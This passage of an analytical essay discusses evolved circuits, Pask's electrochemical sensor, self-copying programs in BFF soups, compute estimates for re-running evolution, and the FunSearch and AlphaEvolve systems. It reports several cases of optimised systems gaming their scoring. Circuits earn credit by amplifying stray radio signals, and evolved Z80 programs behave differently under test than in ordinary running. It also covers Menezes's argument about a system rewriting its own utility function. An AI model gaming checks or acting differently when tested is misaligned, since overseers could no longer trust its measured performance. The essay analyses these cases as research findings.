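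The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for a 1 kHz tone and at 0 volts for a 10 kHz tone, or the reverse. This is easy with a clock, or with a capacitor and resistor to measure time, but Thompson allowed neither. A cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, and one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. In *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, a magazine report from Thompson's laboratory, Taubes (1998) compares the task to telling a year from a decade using only the second hand of a watch, without counting.

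The search was much like Koza's, except that it bred strings of bits instead of trees. It began with 50 random strings. For each one, a computer configured the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the total output voltage during each burst. The score was proportional to

| k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts) |

Thompson adjusted the constants k₁ and k₂, which were nearly equal, so that a circuit that passed its input straight to its output would score zero. Without this adjustment, the search got stuck on such circuits. The best string in each generation survived unchanged, and crossover and mutation produced the other 49. The run took two to three weeks for 5,000 generations, while Thompson worked on something else.

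No circuit in the first generation could do the task, and the best one put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 1,400, the best circuit's output was mostly high for the slow tone and mostly low for the fast one. Thompson thought the waveforms in later generations would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Designers normally keep the transistors in a logic gate fully on or fully off, but these circuits also used the voltages in between. Around generation 4,100, the last unwanted spikes disappeared, and the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

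By then the output was low for the slow tone and high for the fast one, the opposite of generation 1,400. Thompson had decided that the difference between the tones mattered, but his score measured only the size of the difference in output. People choose what a voltage stands for in the AND/OR gate, whereas here which voltage went with which tone depended on the history of the search, and Thompson had to look at an oscilloscope to find out.

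### Cells that no wire joined to the output

Thompson used a program to find out which cells the final circuit needed. It fixed cells at constant values one by one and kept each change that did not worsen the circuit's performance. Only 32 of the 100 cells were needed. Some of these had no connected path to the output. Fixing one such cell badly disrupted the circuit, even though none of its neighbours used the fixed signal.

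These cells must have affected the others by a route that was not in the wiring diagram. Thompson suggested that they might disturb the shared power supply or interact through electromagnetic fields, but he could not establish which. According to Taubes, Thompson estimated that a human design would need 10 to 100 times as many cells, or a clock. The estimate is plausible, but Thompson admitted that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

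The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly within about 5°C of 31.2°C, the range it had experienced during the search. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong voltage a small part of the time.

When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the circuit that had been best scored about 7 percent lower. Another circuit from the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Taubes reports more drastic failures, in which evolved circuits did not work at all on a supposedly identical chip or after the temperature changed by a few degrees. Thompson's own measurements show that temperature affected the tone circuit less severely.

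Thompson next tried to evolve more robust circuits by testing each candidate on five chips at very different temperatures. The method has not found mainstream use, according to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, though engineers now use the small differences between chips to give each one its own identity code.

O1 is false of the evolved circuit, because the same 1,800 bits behaved differently in different parts of one chip. A defender can reply that O1 is about ordinary software. It is very nearly true of ordinary software, but only because chip designers work hard to prevent the kinds of interaction that this circuit used. The defender could also count the chip's physics among the instructions, but that would count against O2, because neither Thompson nor the manufacturer had supplied those interactions as parts to build with.

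Thompson supplied a good scoring rule, but he did not design the mechanism that made the best circuit work. In earlier attempts he had checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a 1, and those searches failed. The continuous score let the search detect slight improvements.

### An oscillator that was a radio

Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, built a board on which a search could connect electronic components in almost any pattern, using about 1,500 switches. In 2002 Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described his attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal. The target was 25 kHz, and the search had ten transistors and no capacitors. For any frequency above 60 Hz, the score was

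a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 readings, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest reading to the highest rewards a steady frequency. Layzell included the term a because oscillation rarely arises by chance among transistors, and his first searches, which lacked this reward, had made no progress. With it, even a circuit that only amplified noise would receive some score.

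Ten of 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when Layzell examined them. They had apparently picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them. The circuit board's copper tracks served as an aerial, connected to an open switch, which had an extremely high resistance. These circuits could score well because the score rewarded any strong, steady signal, whatever its source.

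Other circuits on the board depended on equally odd conditions. One kind stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Some worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was attached, because it formed part of the circuit. When he replaced the transistors of an oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. The oscillators did not oscillate in a computer simulation.

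Layzell wanted a circuit that generated its own signal, so by his standard the radio was a failure. But he had given the search only transistors and switches, and it produced a sensor for something he had not thought to include. Bird and Layzell argue that an ordinary simulation could not have done this. A programmer simulates only the influences that seem relevant, and nobody designing an oscillator would have included radio waves from a nearby computer.

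### Pask's ear

The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask had grown a sensor more than 40 years earlier. His device was a dish of iron sulphate solution with small platinum electrodes. When current flows, threads of metallic iron form between the electrodes. The threads conduct better than the solution, so a thread in use tends to last, while a thread without current dissolves. The total current is limited, so the more one thread carries, the less is left for the others.

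Bird and Di Paolo (2008), in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, recount how Pask and his friend Stafford Beer tested the device one night in 1956 or 1957. They had already cut pieces out of the threads and watched the threads grow back. Pask wondered whether the threads could learn to respond to sound if their survival required it. They hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London to pick up the dawn traffic, and rewarded the device with extra current. Beer remembered Pask looking at the dish and saying, "It's growing an ear."

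In later experiments, about half a day of training produced a network of threads that could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Pask also grew networks that responded to magnetism and to acidity. The evidence is weaker than for the evolved circuits, because Beer could not recall exactly how he and Pask had given the reward that night. But the physical explanation is reasonable, since vibration, magnetic fields and chemistry can all affect how the threads grow. Pask decided when to give extra current but did not specify what structure the threads should form.

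### New words or new letters

The neuroscientist Peter Cariani has used Pask's device to distinguish new combinations of existing primitives from the creation of new primitives, a distinction he draws in *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines* (2009). Bird, Layzell and colleagues, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, compare the first to spelling new words with a given alphabet and the second to adding letters to the alphabet. A set of primitives is closed if a system can only combine its members, and open if the system can add to it.

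A closed set can still be very large. One research robot that Bird and colleagues describe has 16 sensors with 1,024 possible readings each, which allows about 10^48 combinations. But the sensors detect only infrared and ordinary light, so the robot could not tell a magnet from an identical-looking piece of plain iron by looking at it, however it combined the readings.

Cariani (1998) describes this as a limit on learning. If the designer has left out a feature that the task requires, no amount of computing with the other features can replace it. Samuel's checkers program had this limit. A device that can build or alter its own sensors escapes the limit and, Cariani says, gains some "epistemic autonomy" from its designer, meaning control over the kinds of information it receives. In 1998 he thought Pask's devices were the only ones that had found for themselves which features of the world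 were relevant to a task.

It is not obvious that the evolved radio went beyond a closed set of possibilities. The search program in Layzell's computer was an ordinary algorithm that only turned switches on and off, and the list of switches never changed. But the effects of the switches depended on the board and the room, and nobody had listed those effects. An algorithm with a fixed set of instructions can therefore produce a new kind of sensor, as long as its instructions act on physical things.

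### The engine block and the coconut

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about algorithms. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that artificial intelligence as general as an animal's is impossible for anything that works as an algorithm. Their argument is about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an object presents to a creature with goals. A car's engine block can power a car, but it can also form the frame of a tractor, hold down papers or crack coconuts on one of its corners. In steps:

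- U1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
- U2. An algorithm works by deduction from categories that its designers defined, explicitly or implicitly.
- U3. It therefore cannot find a use that those categories do not already contain.
- U4. Organisms can find such uses, because they maintain themselves and so have goals of their own.
- Conclusion: organisms can do things that no algorithm can.

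They compare a program to a box of LEGO bricks, which allow a vast number of constructions but fit together only in fixed ways. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can make things that the bricks alone don't allow. They think a computer program has no equivalent of the tape or the knife. Avida's organisms, for instance, could exploit a "new" source of food only because the researchers had made it a possible food when they set up the simulation.

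Roli and colleagues think a body would not help. They imagine a robot whose goal is to open a coconut and which has only an engine block to use. The robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but could not tell that these were the properties it needed. If the solution took several steps, the early ones would bring no visible progress, so the robot could succeed only by luck.

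There is a gap between U1 and U3. Nobody can list all the prime numbers either, but a short program can test any number it is given. Likewise, a robot could hit a coconut with each object in a workshop without first having a list of objects that can crack it. This might take a very long time, but it is possible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar objection to a book by Landgrebe and Smith. He says the book establishes at most a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, not a logical one.

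The radio is a counterexample to U3. The manufacturer made the copper tracks to carry signals between components, and an algorithm found a way to use them as an aerial, though no one had given it "aerial" as a category. Roli and colleagues could say that the possibility was implicit in the set-up, but then "implicit" would cover anything that could physically happen on a laboratory bench, and U3 would rule out little.

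Roli and colleagues are right that a search needs some sign of progress. Layzell's search failed until he rewarded strong signals, and Thompson's failed until he used a continuous score. But natural selection needs a sign of progress too. Roli and colleagues also hold that organisms have insights that reasoning from fixed categories cannot produce. Their examples include mathematicians and tool-using crows, but crows' ability to solve hard problems does not rule out an algorithm that could solve them in the same way.

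### What a fixed set of instructions leaves open

A program with a fixed set of instructions is not limited to a fixed set of ideas. Avida's one logic instruction, nand, can be combined to build every logic function, and a handful of simple instructions can perform any computation, given enough memory. Similarly, English speakers can name a new discovery without adding a letter to the alphabet. Bird and colleagues say it is undecided whether pure computation can create new primitives, but they define primitives as elements that cannot be derived by combining others. By that definition, no combination of existing elements could count as a primitive, however useful it was.

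This reply works for computing but not for sensing. A program with no thermometer and no information about the weather cannot work out the temperature outside, even if it can perform every possible computation. *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2003) describes the same limit in simulated evolution, where organisms cannot develop ways of interacting with their environment that the designer did not provide. Taylor proposes a software model with a less rigid boundary between organism and environment, but this could give organisms new ways of interacting only with the simulated world.

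Most programs that matter to the argument, however, can interact with the world. Cariani lists several ways to gain new information without growing a new sense organ. One is to act on a thing and observe the result, as the robot could do by pushing the suspected magnet against a nail. Another is to use an instrument that turns a signal into something an existing sense can detect. A Geiger counter, for example, lets people hear clicks that indicate radioactivity, which they cannot perceive directly. A program that can operate laboratory instruments could extend its inputs in the same way. Human beings have learned most of what they know about atoms and galaxies through instruments, using the senses they were born with.

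Cariani also thinks that a brain can form new internal sensors, groups of neurons that respond to patterns in the signals it already receives. This weakens the contrast between combining old primitives and creating new ones. A camera delivers millions of numbers, and a network trained on its pictures can learn to respond to patterns that nobody has named. *Metasensor* (Braccini, 2024) proposes giving robots a layer that searches for the best interpretation of their sensor readings while the robots are in use.

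Jaeger has since put more weight on how living things differ from programs. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he argues that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. In a later blog post, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Comparison of Organism and Algorithmic Capabilities*, he writes that algorithms learn only from "preformatted, preclassified, and preordered data", whereas organisms learn by engaging with the physical world. That description does not fit Thompson's search, which had no data set and learned about the chip by trying circuits on it, although Thompson decided how to score the results.

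Roli and colleagues also say that a program's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, not on the history of its internal organization. *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that a language model's parameters store a lot of this history. That is correct if "history" means memory, but Roli and colleagues mean the history of a system that keeps rebuilding itself, and a file of parameters does not rebuild itself.

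The disagreement is therefore about goals. Layzell's search found a new use for some copper tracks, but it was pursuing a score that Layzell had written. Roli and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that deep learning finds patterns nobody specified. They say the designers still choose what counts as an improvement. This is a reasonable point about whose aims a program serves, and it also applies to Samuel's program, which could not stop trying to win. But it does not support the claim that programs cannot find new uses for things.

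Pask's device complicates the argument for both sides. Its threads dissolved without current, so their response to sound affected whether they lasted. That is closer to having something at stake than anything in Thompson's chip, where discarding a circuit meant only deleting a string of bits. But the threads did not make their own electrodes or power supply, so the device falls far short of the self-manufacture that Jaeger requires. The device also did not run an algorithm, and Roli and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of machines, such as robots made from living cells, could do what they think algorithms can't.

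### Should people credit such a machine with a mind?

Taubes discussed this question with Thompson and his colleague Inman Harvey. Harvey thought people deny consciousness to machines partly because they can see how machines work. Engineers can explain an ordinary computer part by part, but brains remain mysterious, so it seems possible for them to have minds. He expected that people would eventually treat an evolved robot as conscious if it acted as if it were and nobody could analyse it.

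Thompson disagreed with the whole approach. He said he was "incapable of taking part in a discussion of consciousness" and that his work had no bearing on it. He was using evolution to explore new ways of computing, and he thought extending the results to humans was philosophically risky. When pressed, he conceded that evolving a conscious machine might be possible, but he expected it to take an extremely long time and did not think anyone knew how to do it.

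Harvey may well be right about how people would react, but their reaction is not evidence that the machine has a mind. Thompson could not explain his own circuit, and all it did was tell two tones apart. Not understanding a machine, like being surprised by one, is a fact about the observer. It removes one bad reason for denying that the machine has a mind, that an engineer can explain each of its parts, but it is no reason to think the machine has one.

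Harvey gives a better argument in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*. He builds simple robots and simulated creatures, often by artificial evolution, to find out whether they can show foresight, learning or purposeful behaviour. If one does, its makers know that it contains only ordinary physical parts, "with nothing up our sleeves", so the ability requires no further ingredient. They can know this even if they cannot follow how the parts work together.

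Harvey warns against using mental words for individual parts, since a cog in a clock does not keep time. He thinks words such as "goal" and "desire" belong in descriptions of a whole creature's behaviour and apply first to living things that need to survive. He says people may extend them to artificial creatures, but only cautiously.

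## Self-copying programs from random code: evolution with no goal set by a designer

Thompson's chip and Layzell's board were both evolved using a score that a person had written. Avida's organisms were also rewarded, and they began as copies of a hand-written program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues used no score, no rewards and no hand-written copier. They let random programs run on one another, and in many runs self-copying programs took over. The researchers hoped to see this, but their hopes didn't affect which programs lasted.

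### Random programs in pairs

Most of the experiments used BFF, an extension of a deliberately minimal language called Brainfuck. A BFF program is a row of 64 bytes, each with one of 256 values, and ten of those values are instructions. Two markers, called heads, point to positions in the row. Four instructions move a head one place left or right, and two add 1 to or subtract 1 from the byte at the first head. Two more copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and the last two mark the start and end of a loop.

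The "soup" consists of about 131,000 random programs. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random and joins each pair into a row of 128 bytes. It runs the row from the left for a limited number of steps, then cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. Instructions and data share the same row, so running code can rewrite itself or its partner. The computer also occasionally changes a byte at random, but it never scores, copies or removes a program.

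One copier uses the loop `[{.>]` to copy itself. Both heads start at the left end of the joined row. On its first pass, the loop moves the second head one place left, which wraps it around to the right end. It then copies the byte under the first head to that position and moves the first head one place right. As the loop repeats, it writes the left-hand program backwards over its partner. This program was a palindrome, so the backwards copy was identical to the original. Each copy can then overwrite another program when it lands on the left of a pair.

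The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the soup, since many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. Copiers took over within 16,000 epochs in about 40 percent of 1,000 runs. In one run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first copier appeared at epoch 2,355. This copier could not handle zeros, and they spread through the soup until a different family of copiers replaced it.

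### What produced the first copier

When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues removed mutation and used a fixed schedule of pairings, copiers still took over in about half the runs, so random mutation was not necessary. In runs of 128 epochs, long enough for a copier in the original soup to spread, copiers took over 3 times in 1,000. When the researchers put one hand-written copier into the soup, it took over within 128 epochs in 22 percent of runs. They concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

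Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that included some of the same people, corrected this in *BFF*. Compression reveals a copier only after it has spread, so they built a test for single programs. The test runs a program next to random bytes, runs the result next to fresh random bytes, and checks after five rounds whether most of the program is still there. With this test, they could compare how quickly different processes produce a first copier.

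| Source of new programs | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Programs running in pairs, as in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
| Slow mutation (1 byte in 200), all values equally likely | 950 million |
| Slow mutation, with the mix that includes 64 | 1.9 million |

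Random programs with a well-chosen mix of bytes produced a copier about 50 times sooner than the soup did. A copier still has to meet other programs to spread and take over.

The value 64 helps because it makes it easier to set the heads at the starts of the two programs, which are 64 places apart. A person has to understand the language to think of that. By Dembski and Marks's measure, the better mix adds about 8 bits of active information to blind guessing. Without such help, slow mutation needed 190 times as many programs as the soup. The soup is therefore fairly good for an untuned search, though a person who knows what to look for does better.

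### How much the language supplied

One random BFF program in 29 million is a copier, so finding one by blind search has a difficulty of about 25 bits, compared with 133 bits for the Weasel line. Copiers are easy to find in BFF because the language has a copy instruction and a program needs only a short loop to use it.

Self-copying programs arise more easily in some other languages and much less easily in others. In one version of the language Forth, a single instruction copies a byte 64 places along, to the matching position in the partner. That instruction can copy itself, and copiers of whole programs soon evolved from it. Copiers took over almost every Forth soup within 1,000 epochs. Copiers also appeared in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor.

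Self-copying programs never appeared in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and then may jump to another instruction. The soup stayed almost completely random through billions of executions, although a hand-written copier often took over quickly when added. The shortest copier the researchers could write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, the difficulty would be 200 bits.

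A defender of premise O2 can therefore say that the researchers supplied the copiers by choosing languages in which copying is easy. This objection has some merit, because when they moved Forth from separate programs to one long shared row, copiers stopped appearing until they changed the instructions. But they did not have to put a copier into any of these languages, and in BFF they did not need to know what one would look like. The result is still weak evidence for the origin argument's critics for another reason: the researchers could write copiers themselves, whereas Spector's quantum circuits exceeded their designers' abilities.

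### Tierra

In Tierra, an earlier system, the biologist Thomas Ray wrote the first self-copying program by hand. Its descendants filled a virtual computer, where they mutated and competed for memory and processor time. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), they diversified into parasites and into programs that depended on each other. The parasites used other programs' code to copy themselves. Ray did not design the parasites, and no score rewarded them. They could spread because the programs around them had become part of their environment.

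The same paper reports that Koza found self-copying programs by random search in the language Lisp, so such programs had appeared without a hand-written ancestor before the 2024 soups. Tierra and BFF both have natural selection by the standard of *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021), because their programs copy themselves and no person designs the selection. BFF goes further than Tierra because its copying also arose within the system.

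### Life and intelligence as computation

Agüera y Arcas, who works at Google, draws broad conclusions from these soups in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He argues that life is literally computational, because anything that reproduces needs instructions and a mechanism to carry them out. He treats intelligence as the ability to predict and influence one's own future, and sees it as continuous with life. He also thinks that complexity grows mainly when simpler things merge, and offers BFF as an example.

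The soups support the claim that copying can begin without a copier, but they give less support to the claim about merging. Knierim and colleagues, who include Agüera y Arcas, blocked copying steps that joined pieces with too long a history of earlier joins. The first copiers still appeared, but the blocks kept them from taking over. The team no longer considers BFF's interactions a good model of how organisms recombine their genes.

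The copiers also show little intelligence by the book's own definition. The palindrome does the same thing whatever its partner contains, so it predicts nothing. It influences the future only by making copies of itself. The only problem it solves is how to persist, and it has only one way of doing that.

### Is persistence a goal?

Samuel's program could not change its goal of winning, because Samuel had fixed it. In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) argues that the basic difference between designed and evolved systems is that a designer gives a system its utility function, which rates outcomes as better or worse, while natural evolution assigns none. Kinds of organism that keep reproducing remain and the rest disappear, so the implicit goal is the persistence of the kind. Hunger, pain and loneliness guide individuals because they have helped their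 kind persist.

Menezes then argues that a sufficiently capable designed system would rewrite its utility function and then do nothing. His example is a sliding-tile puzzle whose utility function subtracts 1 point for each step taken and adds 100 if the tiles are in order. The best solution takes two steps and scores 98. A program that can edit the function could make every position worth infinity and leave the tiles alone. But it will prefer this only if it judges the edit by the new function. Spending a step on the edit scores −1 under the old function, because the tiles are still out of order, so a program that chooses by its current aims would solve the puzzle.

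Even if that argument fails, Menezes is right that nobody assigned persistence to the copiers. But that doesn't make persistence their own goal. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones without trying to. Similarly, the loop `[{.>]` runs the same way whether its copies are spreading or dying out, and nothing in it detects the difference. A hungry animal changes what it does until it has eaten, which is a much better reason than persistence to credit it with a goal.

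Samuel's program adjusted its play to try to win, although Samuel chose that aim. The self-copying programs have no aim set by a designer, but they can't pursue an aim either, so freedom from a designer's aims doesn't by itself make a program able to pursue one.

### Giving the soup problems to solve

Menezes considers genetic programming an unclear case, because programs persist in it by solving problems that people set. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, built a system that mixes such problems with self-copying. They started with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes, divided among 32 regions, and gave each region a polynomial to calculate. A program that calculated it correctly for three test inputs had a 100 percent chance of being paired with another, reduced by a penalty for taking many steps. One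 that failed had a 30 percent chance. The system itself never copied programs, so a program that solved its problem but couldn't copy itself would soon be overwritten.

Copying and problem-solving evolved together. The first successful copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved problems fell. Later copiers used a Z80 instruction that moves a whole block of memory, which took only a few bytes and left room for calculation. These copiers took over even when there were no problems to solve, because they survived mutation better, but having problems to solve sped up the takeover.

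Some programs also came to behave differently in tests and pairings. The Z80 has a small store called register D, which held the input, a number from 0 to 15, during a test and always held 0 during a pairing. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that stopped early if D was not 0, which saved steps in the test without interrupting their copying. The researchers had not intended D as a signal.

This bears on premise M3, that only people supply meaning. When the test input is 0, such a program continues as if it were in a pairing. On Millikan's account of selection and meaning, that looks like a mistake even if no one interprets D. But the researchers wrote the tests and the penalty, so D's meaning may still come from them, as with the coin testers that an engineer bred. The pure soup avoids that problem, but the palindrome has no comparable signal to be wrong about.

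### The cost of repeating evolution

A BFF run of 16,000 epochs executes at most about 10^13 instructions. Evolving human intelligence would take vastly more. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, whose estimate came up in connection with genetic programming, start with 10^19 insects, give each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to cover other animals. That makes 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Simulating a neuron takes between about 1 and 10^10 operations per second, depending on the detail. Fitting a billion years into one year means running a billion times faster than life:

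10^25 × (1 to 10^10) × 10^9 = 10^34 to 10^44 operations per second

(The lower figure given earlier, 10^31, is the one the paper prints, but its inputs give 10^34.)

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses a similar calculation as one of six guides to how much computing it might take to train an AI that transforms the economy. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) explains the steps. About 10^21 nematode worms, at 10^4 operations per second each, perform 10^25 operations per second, and larger-brained animals add a roughly comparable amount. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, so the total is about 10^41 operations. Sempere is concerned that this leaves out the computing needed to simulate the environment.

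The world's AI chips are nowhere near this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number running at the end of 2025 at roughly 16 million, counted as equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which suggests about 42 million now. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so:

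- All the chips together: 4.2 × 10^7 × 2 × 10^15 ≈ 8 × 10^22 operations per second
- In a year: about 2.6 × 10^30 operations
- Time to reach 10^41: about 40 billion years

That is almost three times the age of the universe, with every AI chip in the world running at full speed. If capacity kept growing 2.6 times a year, then in about 25 years the world's chips could do the same computation in a single year. But Epoch AI notes that spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, so such growth would need an economic transformation.

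People could also evolve intelligence more efficiently than nature did. Much of natural selection acted on traits such as immune systems, and mutations that are always fatal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such inefficiencies could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, for all anyone knows. A reduction of eleven orders would bring their lowest estimate within reach of today's chips, but five would fall far short. The calculation shows that repeating natural evolution by brute force is impossible for now, but it can't rule out evolving intelligence artificially.

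It is even less informative about other methods. Language models have settled open mathematical problems after training that used a tiny fraction of 10^41 operations. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's headline forecast, which centred on the 2050s, is now implausibly late.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

All these estimates assume that a planet like Earth would usually produce intelligence if it had the same amount of time again. Shulman and Bostrom explain why the fact that intelligence evolved here doesn't show that this is fairly likely. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved. If it took extraordinary luck, a simulation might have to repeat the history of a vast number of planets to produce intelligence.

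Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. On one view, we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers of some kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. All such beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so finding it on ours doesn't favour either easy or hard evolution. On another view, we should also favour hypotheses under which more observers like us exist. Our existence then favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000, enough to outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom recognize that many people will distrust so strong a conclusion from so little evidence.

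Evidence from other species avoids part of the problem, because our existence did not require crows or octopuses to be clever. The last ancestor we share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use separately from us, which counts against the idea that those abilities need enormous luck. But the worm already had neurons, and evolving those may have been the lucky step. Also, no other surviving lineage has reached human intelligence.

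Soup experiments don't have this selection effect, because the researchers are there to count the runs that fail. About 60 percent of BFF soups produced no takeover in 16,000 epochs, and no SUBLEQ soup produced one. These counts are evidence of how easily copying begins in a given language, but not of how easily it began in chemistry or how often copiers become intelligent.

### Does the novelty continue?

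Life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years, which researchers call open-ended evolution. Nobody appears to have built a program that does this without stalling. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Tierra's dynamics as interesting but limited. Their own soups keep changing after the first takeover, as when one kind of Z80 copier replaces another, but most of the changes improve how programs copy themselves. The team leaves open how complex such systems can become.

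Cicala and colleagues show most clearly how evolution stalls and what helps. When the entire population worked on one problem at a time, it solved at most 15 of the 32 problems, all among the simplest. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. Programs solved many more problems when the researchers divided the population into 32 connected regions and drew 5 percent of pairings from the whole population. Solutions to easy problems spread into regions with harder ones and became starting points there. Without contact between regions, nothing beyond straight-line formulas evolved, but too much contact also hurt results.

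Those stepping stones came from a human-written list of polynomials, and progress still levelled off. The researchers attribute this to the 32-byte limit on programs and to programs having no way to cooperate on a problem. They also tried a version in which the computer copied the programs, so the programs didn't have to evolve self-copying. Populations in that version reached solutions by less varied routes but solved more of the hard problems.

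## AlphaEvolve and self-rewriting agents: evolution guided by language models

Genetic programming never produced long programs, probably because a random change to working software usually breaks it. A language model trained on human code can propose changes that usually leave the program running. Since 2023, researchers have used such models in place of random mutation and crossover, and the resulting searches have discovered new mathematical objects. These searches test premise O2 in a new way, because much of the knowledge that guides them comes from people, mostly people other than the designers of the search.

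### FunSearch

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, made its best-known discovery on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points, with coordinates that are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Three different points lie on a line if their coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. In two dimensions, the largest cap sets have four points, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points to choose from, and nobody knows how large a cap set can be.

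Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, wrote most of the program by hand. It takes the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The search had to find only the function that assigns the priorities, starting from a version that gave every point a priority of 0. FunSearch repeated this loop:

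1. Pick two priority functions from a database, favouring short ones with high scores.
2. Put both in a prompt, the worse one first, label them versions 0 and 1, and add the opening line of a version 2.
3. Have a language model write the rest of version 2.
4. Run the whole program with the new function. The score is the size of the cap set.
5. Store the function in the database, unless it crashed, ran out of time or gave an invalid set.

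FunSearch divides its database into separate "islands" to keep the functions varied. It periodically clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good function from one of the others.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known, although only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. The language model's parameters never changed, so anything learned during a run was stored in its database.

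FunSearch produces short programs, not just lists of points, so people could read the results and contribute to the search again. On a related problem, the researchers noticed that an evolved function treated the coordinates symmetrically. They then limited the search to symmetric solutions and solved a case that had been too large before.

### Taking the system apart

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) reports tests in which the team removed one part of FunSearch at a time. The task was to build a set of 3,003 vectors for constructing large cap sets.

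| Version | Runs out of five that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 |
| A single island | 0 |
| No evolution: the same starting prompt every time | 0 |
| No hand-written program around the evolved function | 0 |
| Random mutations instead of a language model | 0 |

The last version is the closest to Koza's method. The researchers wrote a list of possible mutations and tried to tune it so that FunSearch's best programs were reachable, but they kept finding operations they had left out. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 vectors short of the full size, which the complete system had reached after about two million programs. Even so, random mutation did better than the researchers expected, reaching up to 92 percent of the full size. They credited the hand-written program and the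 selection.

With only five runs of each version, the difference between two successes and one means little. The failure of random mutation is much better evidence, because that method had 25 times as many attempts and human help in choosing the mutations.

### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved single functions of up to 20 lines. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), evolves whole files, which can be hundreds of lines long, and needs thousands of proposals instead of millions. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes the code that scores each version. The model's prompt contains earlier programs with their scores and any background the user provides. The model responds with the passages of code it would replace and the new code for each. To save time, the evaluator can try each new program on easy tests first and drop it if it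 does badly.

AlphaEvolve's most prominent result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. The saving compounds for large matrices, because each entry in the small grid can stand for a block of a larger one. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the count falls by about 12 percent, from 49^6 to 48^6. People already knew of methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those don't work on blocks. AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known count for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes.

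AlphaEvolve evolved a search program, and that program found this method. The program began as a standard procedure that gradually adjusts numbers to reduce an error. Over 15 mutations, the language models added random noise, a limit on large values that tightened and relaxed in cycles, and a penalty for values far from whole or half numbers. People had asked for nearly whole numbers in the prompt, so the idea behind the penalty came partly from them.

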